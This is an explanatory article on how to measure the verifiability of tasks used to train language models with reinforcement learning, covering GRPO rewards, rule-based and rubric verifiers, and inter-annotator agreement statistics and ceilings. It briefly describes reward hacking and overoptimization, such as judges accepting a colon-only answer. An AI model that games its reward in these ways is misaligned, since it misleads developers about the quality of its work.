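# Measuring how verifiable a task is through agreement, cost and resolution delay

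## What a measure of verifiability is for

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers usually train it in stages, first to predict the next token across a very large body of existing text, and later on its own output through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The score is the algorithm's only information about how good an attempt was.

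Some tasks are easier to score than others. A few lines of code can mark a sum, but marking medical advice takes a physician, or a model that imitates one, and two physicians may well mark it differently. A forecast of next year's inflation has a correct answer, but nobody can look it up until next year. People who train models call this difference verifiability, and researchers have tried to measure it, for instance by counting how often independent judges agree, or by working out what a check costs or how long it takes for the correct answer to be known. Any such number is a verifiability index, a measurement of a task that should show how reliably anyone can check its answers.

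### How a score changes the model

One widely used algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model receives a prompt and samples a group of G answers, which differ because sampling is random. A verifier, meaning any procedure that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a judgment, gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm then works out how far each answer stands above or below its own group, a quantity known as the advantage:

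A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The update raises the probability of the tokens in an answer if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A cap on how far one update can move the model and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy limit the change.

Suppose the prompt is 3/4 + 1/2 and the model's four answers are "5/4", "5/4." with a full stop, "4/6" and "1". A checker that compares strings accepts only the first, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the first answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The second answer is also correct, and a checker that ignored the full stop would give rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The string comparison therefore trains the model against a correct answer as strongly as against the two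 wrong ones. If the checker rejected all four answers, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group.

A training run repeats this on a scale that rules out most human checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, which required about 5.3 million verdicts. One person spending a minute on each would need about 44 working years. The run used automatic checks, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

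### Where the reward comes from

The checks in that run were rule-based verifiers, which are programs that judge an answer by fixed rules. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. Reinforcement learning on the results of such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a term introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, points out that a program returns the same score every time, needs almost no resources to run, and is harder to game than a learned scorer. But such rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey.

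When an answer has several parts to get right, a trainer can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a judge mark the answer against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science, using a language model as the judge and 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. They gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, so an answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one gets a reward of 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. If the only criterion is "matches the known answer", this method is the same as RLVR.

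A reward model scores answers directly, without the list, after learning from human or AI judgments. To build one for helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer clearly won. The developers used such preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

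Answers can also be checked against what later happens. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast events and scored the forecasts once the events had resolved, without annotators. *FutureWorld* (2026), a live training environment for forecasters, uses the reward −(p − z)², where p is the probability the model gave and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not.

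### Five properties and the numbers that track them

The best-known account of what makes a task checkable is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task depends on five properties. The list is a useful guide to what the various indices are meant to measure, whether or not his prediction about AI is right.

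| Wei's property | What Wei means by it | Indices that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Inter-annotator agreement: how often independent judges give an item the same label. Expert–novice gap: how differently experts and non-experts judge the same answers |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | Resolution delay: the time between giving an answer and learning whether it was right |
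| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Cost ratio: the cost of checking an answer to a stated accuracy, divided by the cost of producing it. Resolved fraction: the share of items whose truth has become known by a given time |
| Low noise | The verdict follows true quality closely | False positive rate: the share of wrong answers accepted. False negative rate: the share of right answers rejected |
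| Continuous reward | One can rank many solutions to the same problem | No index of its own |

These measures fit Wei's list only loosely. Wei describes objective truth as agreement, which annotation studies can measure, often with kappa, a coefficient that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. But judges can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, and they can agree about one that has none. Resolved fraction also fits poorly, because Wei assumes that a check ends in a verdict.

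Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack the fifth property and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. Another option is to use rubrics. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a method that trains on checklists, gives 2/3 to a response that meets two of three requirements, where a single pass-or-fail verdict would give it zero. The drawback is that incomplete answers also earn some reward.

### The task and the verifier

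Even in elementary mathematics, automatic checkers can reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Rejecting a rewrite is therefore always a checker error, and no human needs to confirm it. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were settings of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. White space and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures under that library's default setting.

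Xin trained no models, and real models produce stray line breaks less often than the test did, so the percentages are weak evidence of how badly training would suffer. They do show that one task can have four different values of the same index, because the value is a property of the checker and its settings.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier emits. Whether a correct verdict exists and when it will be known are questions about the intended reward alone, and so about the task. The false positive and false negative rates describe the gap between the two rewards, and so concern the verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that even the intended reward involves a choice, because a designer must decide whether a right answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as right.

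A check often covers only part of what the designer wants. A program that fails a public test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain a bug the tests don't cover. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats such checks as a separate class, in which a rejection is far more reliable than an acceptance.

How verifiable a task is also depends on money and preparation. Wei observes that the same competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone has the answer key. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) go further in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, calling verifiability "ultimately a function of available resources and compute". Their example is the airflow around an engineering design. Checking one prototype by simulation is easy, but a high-fidelity run takes hours, so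 the task is hard to verify for someone training a model who needs thousands of runs.

Most indices mix properties of the task with the conditions under which it is judged. Agreement between judges, for example, also depends on who the judges are and what information they have. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that when a medical case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians would disagree about it were 2.55 times as high as for cases with no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds hardly differed (1.01 times). Agreement therefore partly reflects how the question is written, but this effect explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so rewriting the cases would not make the physicians unanimous.

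### Four tasks along the range

Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as objective as a task gets. Wei uses it as an example of a task that takes as much work to check as to do, which would give it a cost ratio near one. A computer does both instantly, so the ratio hardly matters. The danger is that the checker accepts wrong answers. One of Xin's four checkers allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. It passed every off-by-one answer it judged from 10,000 upwards and none below. For a 900-digit sum, that tolerance would accept any answer whose first five digits were right.

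HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, is the standard example of grading medical answers by rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Borgohain and Mariathas examined 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, had judged whether a response met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones. A reward built on such a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits one that matters, and Gupta and Joshi stress that a better judge fixes only the first problem.

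The outcome of a forecast is objective and costs nothing to collect, but it comes late. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Under a squared-error reward, if an event with a true probability of 80% fails to happen, a forecaster who correctly said 80% scores −0.64, while one who said 30% scores −0.09. The reward reliably favours honest probabilities only over many forecasts.

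A poem may have no correct verdict, however long one waits. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on tasks including creative writing, reports sampling the judge seven times to average out its random variation, but says that more sampling cannot remove real ambiguity about which text is better. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures on human agreement, and most are low. For example, crowd ratings of how funny 10,000 texts were had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

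Yet in *Shaer* (2026), a study of machine-written Arabic poetry, three annotators scoring poems on a fixed rubric reached an alpha of 0.756 for "poeticness" and 0.901 for coherence. These figures are weak grounds for treating the quality of Arabic poetry as more objective than that of jokes, because a shared rubric can teach judges to apply the same standard. Their agreement is then evidence of how consistently they apply the standard, not of whether it picks out good poems. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reported that reward models' performance dropped by 42 percentage points on pairs of texts that were matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length and differed only in subjective quality.

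### Can a trainer trust the reward?

A developer looks up an index to learn whether a good value means that the reward is safe to train on. A reward is safe in this sense if the true quality of the answers rises as the measured reward rises during training. Training past the point where this holds is called overoptimization.

An index of verifiability may not predict how well a reward works in training, because researchers measure the index on a fixed sample of answers, and training then shifts the answers toward whatever the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response that consisted only of a colon. A judge with that weakness could match physicians on every ordinary answer in a test set, and the weakness would not show up in the index. A reward with a mediocre index value might also be usable, because some errors are unrelated to what the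 model writes. The model cannot learn to exploit these errors, and over millions of verdicts they may do little more than slow learning.

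## Calculating agreement between annotators

Researchers can measure inter-annotator agreement by having several people label the same items independently and then comparing the labels. This doesn't require an answer key, so it suits tasks such as medical advice, where none exists. The calculation must account for chance, because people who label at random also agree some of the time.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

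Raw agreement is the share of items that two judges label the same way. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey from 2008, illustrate it with two people, A and B, who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information:

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
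| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two agree on 20 + 50 items, so raw agreement is 0.70. Now suppose that each had labelled at random but used each label as often as in the table. Both would say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the items and "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so they would agree on 54% by luck. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond luck and divides it by the most there could have been:

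κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

Here A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when A_o equals A_e, and negative when A_o is lower than A_e.

The correction for chance matters when comparing tasks, because luck plays a larger part in some than in others. Two people who guess evenly between the labels agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three. Researchers have not settled on how high kappa should be, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". Landis and Koch proposed a scale in 1977 on which values between 0.4 and 0.6 are "moderate". Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, came to treat 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose.

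### More judges and finer scales

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two judges. Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more by counting the pairs of judges who agree. If two judges call an utterance a statement and a third calls it a request, one pair out of three agrees and the item scores 1/3. Observed agreement is the average of these scores. Fleiss' kappa calculates expected agreement from the pooled labels of all the judges, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each judge's label frequencies separately. Pooling the labels in the table above gives a kappa of 0.341 instead of 0.348, and the difference is usually about this small.

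Both kappas treat every disagreement as equally bad, which suits categories but not scores. Krippendorff's alpha lets the researcher say how far apart two labels are:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between judgments of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between judgments paired without regard to item. For numerical scores, the usual distance is the squared difference, so the distance between 7 and 8 is 1 and the distance between 3 and 8 is 25. Alpha can be computed with other distances, but they give different values for the same data.

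The table below draws on *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures. It includes Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed for data in which one label is much more common than the rest.

| Measure | Judges | Labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Pairs | Categories | Ignores luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Exactly two | Categories | Unstable when label frequencies or judges' habits differ |
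| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Categories | Needs equally many labels for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Categories, ranks or scores | Depends on the chosen distance |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Categories | Less common, so harder to compare with other work |

### When one label dominates

The choice of coefficient can change how verifiable a task appears. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked professional annotators whether exam and quiz questions in five languages were culturally sensitive, roughly meaning that they required local knowledge. Three native speakers labelled 100 questions in each language. The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence tests, so nearly all of them required local knowledge, and 277 of the 300 Danish labels were "culturally sensitive". All three annotators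 agreed on 84% of the Danish questions, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89% on average. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, but AC1 was 0.88.

Both coefficients follow from the same counts. When 92.3% of labels are identical, random labelling produces agreement of 0.923² + 0.077², or about 0.858. The observed figure, 0.893 before rounding, barely exceeds that:

κ = (0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) ≈ 0.25

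For two labels, AC1 instead estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the more common label. This estimate shrinks as that label becomes more common. Here it is 0.142, so AC1 is (0.893 − 0.142) / (1 − 0.142) ≈ 0.88.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa in cases like this. Judges who give everything the common label will nearly always agree, so the test is whether they agree on the rare label. The Danish annotators mostly did not. The published counts imply that at least one annotator marked each of 18 questions as not culturally sensitive, but all three did so for only two. This reading is more useful for someone building a reward, because judges who agree only that most answers are fine give GRPO few reliable differences in reward to learn from.

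The low kappa for the Danish questions is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.51, because there were so few examples of the rare label. The Norwegian questions had a more even mix of labels, and the average pair of annotators agreed on only 77% of them, with a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.60. The Danish questions therefore look easier to judge than the Norwegian ones by raw agreement and AC1, but harder by kappa. Readers need the label counts as well as the coefficient to see why.

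### Preferences between research reports

When judges choose between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so lopsided labels are not a problem. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of this kind on long reports that language models had written to answer research questions in Chinese and English. They recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree. For each pair of reports, three of these people independently chose the one that better met the need behind the question. Under the guidelines, they had to read both reports in full, and the suggested time was 10 to 15 minutes per pair.

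Over 5,651 comparisons, pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.412 to 0.444, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.412 across pairs of experts. All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on these labels.

Agreement varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues describe the first two as more verifiable and the last two as inherently subjective. Most people would probably have guessed this order. The comparison is reasonably fair because the same pool of experts followed the same instructions for every topic.

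But the differences between topics are modest. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so the kappas for law and the arts correspond to raw agreement of about 75% and 67%. Some of that eight-point gap could come from how closely matched the two reports were in each topic. Even law's kappa is well below 0.8. Many legal questions have settled answers, but the experts were judging which of two long reports served a reader better, and lawyers who agree about the law can disagree about that. The ranking of topics therefore applies only to this question. A different question, such as whether a report cites the right statute, could produce a different order.

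### Figures for professional and medical work

Other recent studies of whole pieces of work report similar raw figures. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test built from real professional tasks, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, but this figure can't be compared directly with Lv and colleagues' 71.4%, because GDPval's graders could declare a tie, and a tie against a win counted as half an agreement. Under that rule, graders who picked at random among win, tie and loss would score about 56%.

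Medical judges usually mark single criteria as "met" or "not met". Borgohain and Mariathas found a disagreement rate on HealthBench that corresponds to 77.5% raw agreement. Researchers often summarise these data with macro-F1, which treats one physician's labels as predictions of another's, computes an accuracy score called F1 separately for each verdict, and averages the two. According to *ClinConsensus*, giving both verdicts equal weight makes the measure less sensitive to lopsided labels. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building clinical language models, reports that the HealthBench physicians score 0.672 against one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports slightly lower raw agreement (75.6%) but a higher macro-F1 (0.756). The original HealthBench labels probably have the lower macro-F1 because one verdict is much more common than the other.

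Two further studies show the range of agreement. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI specialists rated how far current AI could automate various work tasks, and their alpha was 0.539. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of professional work with visual material, three experts marked deliverables criterion by criterion and almost always agreed. The first row of the table gives an older linguistic task for comparison.

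| What the judges decided | Source | Raw agreement | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 13 functions an utterance has (1997) | Artstein and Poesio | – | Kappa 0.83 |
| Whether professional work meets a precise criterion | Singh and colleagues | 99.8% | – |
| Whether a medical answer meets a criterion (HealthBench) | Borgohain and Mariathas; *MeditronFO* | 77.5% | Macro-F1 0.672 |
| The same, in Japanese | *JHealthBench-L* | 75.6% | Kappa 0.512 |
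| Which of two research reports is better | Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | Kappa 0.428 |
| Whether a model's or a professional's work is better | *GDPval* | 70.8%, with half credit for ties | – |
| How far AI can automate a task | *Future of Work with AI Agents* | – | Alpha 0.539 |

### What moves the number when the task stays the same

Different instructions explain much of the gap between 70.8% and 99.8% in this table. Both figures measure agreement between experts judging professional deliverables, and Singh and colleagues calculated it the same way as GDPval. But GDPval's graders gave an overall preference, while each criterion in MKA states the expected value, tolerance or property. The tasks also differ, and Singh and colleagues counted only the more heavily weighted criteria, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, it's hard to imagine experts agreeing on 99.8% of overall preferences.

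A precise rubric can also hide disagreement by settling it before the judging starts. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and pairs of rubrics differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. High agreement under one fixed rubric does not show whether another expert would have written the same rubric.

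Agreement also depends on whether annotators score answers or rank them. When annotators in the business study gave answers absolute scores, only 46.7% of score pairs fell within ten percentage points of each other. To agree on absolute scores, annotators must share a scale as well as an ordering. If one annotator gives two answers 60 and 70 and another gives them 80 and 90, they agree on which is better but differ by 20 points on each.

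How a study handles ties also affects agreement. Lv and colleagues banned ties because, in pilot studies, they were concentrated on borderline pairs and made those the noisiest part of the data. They also discarded any pair that still had no majority after a fourth expert had voted. Dropping hard cases can raise agreement considerably. If judges agree on 90% of clear pairs and 50% of borderline ones, and a third of the pairs are borderline, overall agreement is about 77%. Leaving out the borderline pairs raises it to 90%.

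Selecting closely matched outputs can also lower agreement. Lv and colleagues filtered out weak reports and kept the two best for each question, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Agreement on a task should therefore fall as the model improves, so a figure measured on an early version will probably overstate how reliable the reward is later in training.

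Agreement also depends on who the judges are, including whether they are experts or lay people. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring student essays, a single rater appeared to cause extremely low agreement on one criterion in one of the tasks, though agreement on the total scores stayed stable. Lv and colleagues admitted only experts who matched the researchers' own labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and they reviewed any batch in which kappa fell below 0.4.

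Such quality control makes sense when the aim is clean data, but it makes agreement a weaker measure of the task. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, insist that judges work independently from written instructions fixed in advance, because people who confer or have worked together for years may agree for reasons that no outsider could reproduce. The alpha of 0.539 in *Future of Work with AI Agents* comes from a protocol that used extra reviews to keep each task's ratings close together, so fully independent ratings might have agreed even less. James adds that tight deadlines can inflate agreement, since hurried people fall back on superficial judgments.

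### Asking the same judge twice

Low agreement between judges can arise because they hold different standards or because each is inconsistent, among other reasons. Retest agreement, or intra-annotator agreement, helps to tell these two causes apart. The researcher gives a judge some of the same items again after a delay, then calculates raw agreement or kappa between the first and second sets of labels as if they came from two people.

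Suppose two annotators share a standard and each makes random errors on 10% of yes-or-no items. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and each will also match their own earlier labels 82% of the time. If annotators instead match themselves 95% of the time and each other only 71%, random errors can't explain the difference, so their standards must differ.

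In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) propose reading agreement between annotators together with each annotator's agreement with themselves. If annotators agree with themselves but not with each other, the task is probably subjective, and several views may be equally valid. If they agree with neither themselves nor each other, the items are ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is careless. The paper only plans an experiment to test this reading, so it has no results to support it.

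Few researchers measure retest agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it, over half of them about machine translation. Most of the 56 repeated the items within the same session or gave too little detail to tell whether they had. Judges who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. Two of the studies varied the delay, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and in both, consistency fell as the delay grew.

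When training a model, the two causes call for different remedies. Averaging one judge's repeated verdicts reduces the effect of random slips, but not the effect of the judge's personal standard. A reward based on a single consistent judge would therefore be stable, but the model would learn that judge's taste. The same applies to sampling a language-model judge several times.

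## What agreement implies about the best score a model can reach

Lv and colleagues treated the 71.4% agreement between their experts as a practical upper bound for a model. The reasoning is that a model can hardly match an expert more often than another expert does. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the belief that human agreement limits machine performance. They quoted six papers that state it, some by prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional literature search service could find a source that established it.

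Disagreement among annotators limits how high a model can score against their labels. The highest score a model can reach, called the agreement ceiling, is usually higher than the agreement rate, but the agreement rate alone does not determine by how much.

### From an agreement rate to a range of ceilings

Take a task with two possible answers, such as choosing the better of two reports. Suppose that a share p of all suitable annotators would choose the more popular answer to a given item. The majority's margin is s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Two random annotators agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one, which has the probability

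p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + s²) / 2

A model scores best by always picking the more popular answer, which matches a random annotator with probability p, or (1 + s)/2. If 80% of annotators prefer report A, two random annotators agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches a random annotator 80% of the time. The model's rate is higher because it never picks the minority answer, whereas a random annotator sometimes does.

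Writing E[·] for the average over all items, the agreement rate a and the ceiling c are

a = (1 + E[s²]) / 2  and  c = (1 + E[s]) / 2

Since s lies between 0 and 1, s² is never larger than s, so c is at least a. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so E[s] is at most √E[s²], which equals √(2a − 1). Together these give

a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For an agreement rate a of 71.4%, 2a − 1 is 0.428 and its square root is 0.654. The ceiling is therefore between 71.4% and about 82.7%. Lv and colleagues' figure is the lowest ceiling consistent with their data.

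At 71.4% agreement, the ceiling is lowest if every item is either unanimous or evenly split. In that case, 42.8% of items are unanimous, and a model can get all of them right. The other 57.2% are evenly split, and it can score at most 50% on them. The ceiling is highest if every item has the same margin, with 82.7% of annotators on one side and 17.3% on the other.

Researchers have assumed each of these extremes. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009) divides items into easy ones, on which everyone agrees, and hard ones, on which annotators flip a coin. Kappa then estimates the share of easy items. *TripScore* (2025), a travel-planning study, instead assumes that annotators err equally often on every item. With three possible labels, it converts 71.69% agreement into a ceiling of 83.9%. As a check, it predicts from the same assumption how often all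 three annotators agree, and the prediction is close to the observed 59.0%. But a suitable mix of unanimous items and items labeled at random, most of them between two of the three labels, would produce the same two agreement figures with a ceiling of only 71.7%.

This check has no power when there are only two labels, because the share of items on which three annotators all agree is then always (3a − 1)/2, whatever the mix of items. For Lv and colleagues' experts, the formula gives 57.1%, close to the 57.8% they reported, but this match doesn't show where in the range their ceiling lies. Narrowing the range requires at least four votes on the same item.

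The ceiling also depends on what the model is scored against. Developers often use a panel's majority vote, which filters out some of the minority votes. With 71.4% agreement, the ceiling against the majority vote of three annotators could be from 71.4% to about 92%. A model can therefore score far above the agreement rate without being better than the annotators. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of judging scientific figures, two people's ratings fell within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while a model's fell within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time. According to the paper, these are different quantities, and the results do not show that the model checks captions better than people do.

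### Models that beat their annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test the belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Each item was a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two simulated annotators independently labelled it 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so they nearly always agreed about extreme values, but their labels were close to random when x was near zero. Both labelled the same 100 test items. Each also labelled a different half of 1,000 training items, and the researchers fitted a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to the combined training labels.

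Over 100 repetitions, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16. For this set-up, the formulas above give an agreement rate of about 59% and a ceiling of about 67.5%, so the model had essentially reached the ceiling. It had learned to give the more likely label every time, though no annotator had done so.

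Agreement and model performance were also correlated across the simulations, at 0.48. But all 100 simulations used the same task and the same annotators, so this correlation came from chance differences in the labels. When an annotator happened to give the more likely label more often than usual, both the other annotator and the model matched that annotator more often. The derivation is a better reason to expect agreement to predict performance across tasks, because both ends of the range rise with a. The prediction is loose, since a task with 75% agreement can have a lower ceiling than one with 70%.

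In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for saying 1, varied how consistent they were, and hid from the model a second variable that the annotators used. In some runs they also made the model's answers random. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations, and in 26 of the 27 where its answers were not random. Its lead grew when the annotators differed more, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. Hiding the second variable reduced the lead. A model can reach the ceiling only if it has the information that the annotators used. Older language systems often lacked that information, which may be why the belief survived.

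Boguslav and Cohen had already found 20 real systems, reported in six papers, that outperformed the agreement between annotators on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony. The median agreement for these systems was 0.75 and the median performance was 0.836. Most of the comparisons set a kappa against an F1 score. These two measures are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but not when they choose between "lie" and "truth". Some of the 20 systems might therefore not outperform the agreement if both were calculated with the same measure. Richie and colleagues' simulations avoid this problem by using the same measure for both.

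A model that beats human agreement may still label cases poorly. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. One question was whether the image showed a medical device such as a pacemaker. On the 50 X-rays where the five had split three to two, Gemini's F1 was 0.75 and the three radiologists' was 0.72. On the 345 where the five were unanimous, Gemini scored 0.76 and the three radiologists 0.98. The split cases made a weak model look as good as an expert because even experts score little better than chance on them.

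*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports a similar pattern for language. A language model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its agreement with the human majority (an alpha of 0.72) slightly exceeded the agreement among the humans (0.70). On items where all the humans agreed, the model's alpha was 0.83 and the humans' was 1.00. This comparison is unfair to the model because choosing items on which the humans agree guarantees them a perfect score. The X-ray study avoids the problem because the three radiologists it tested did not help sort the images.

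### Estimating the ceiling from repeated votes

With several votes per item, a researcher can try to measure the ceiling instead of bounding it. A common method, leave-one-out, compares each rater with the majority of the others and averages the results. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to graphic design. Professional designers, in two groups of five, compared images from four generators on nine criteria such as typography and colour harmony, so every pair of images has five votes. Zhu and colleagues score each pair by dividing the larger vote count by five. The average is 0.741, which they treat as the natural upper bound for a model trained to imitate the panel.

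Their formula doesn't leave any rater out, because each rater's own vote still counts towards the majority. This matters a great deal with only five raters, as the table shows by adding five imaginary raters who toss coins.

| Vote | Share of pairs, designers | Share of pairs, coin-tossers | Score by the formula | Score with the rater left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
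| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Average, designers** | | | **0.741** | **0.602** |
| **Average, coin-tossers** | | | **0.6875** | **0.5** |

The two scoring rules differ only for 3–2 votes. Removing one of the three majority voters leaves a 2–2 tie, which earns half a point. Removing a minority voter leaves a 3–1 majority against that person, which earns nothing. The average score is therefore 3/5 × 1/2, or 0.3.

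Five people tossing coins would thus have a ceiling of 0.6875, although no model can predict a coin toss better than chance. The designers' 0.741 is only about five percentage points higher. (*TASTE* lists the random value as 0.625, but that is the probability of a 3–2 vote, not the average majority share.) The corrected figure of 0.602 measures how well a typical designer predicts the majority of the other four. It isn't a ceiling either, since a model can predict the majority better than one designer does.

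The same votes allow a sounder estimate. Pairs of designers agree 57.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling against a random designer between 0.576 and 0.695. With five votes per comparison, we can narrow this range. The share of unanimous votes should equal (1 + 10E[s²] + 5E[s⁴])/16, where s is the margin of preference on a comparison, so we can use that share to estimate how unevenly the margins are spread. The ceiling then lies between about 0.63 and 0.69 against a random designer, and between about 0.70 and 0.81 against the majority of the five. The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the data scored 0.611 against that majority, which is about as good as a single designer and well below the ceiling.

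Another method, split-half, randomly divides each item's raters into two groups and checks how often the groups' majorities agree. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*UrbanAlign*, 2026) did this 100 times with public votes on which of two street scenes looks safer, livelier or more boring. The halves agreed on 81.6% of safety comparisons. Their model scored 81.8% on safety, and they suggest that the category is "fully solved within the noise margin".

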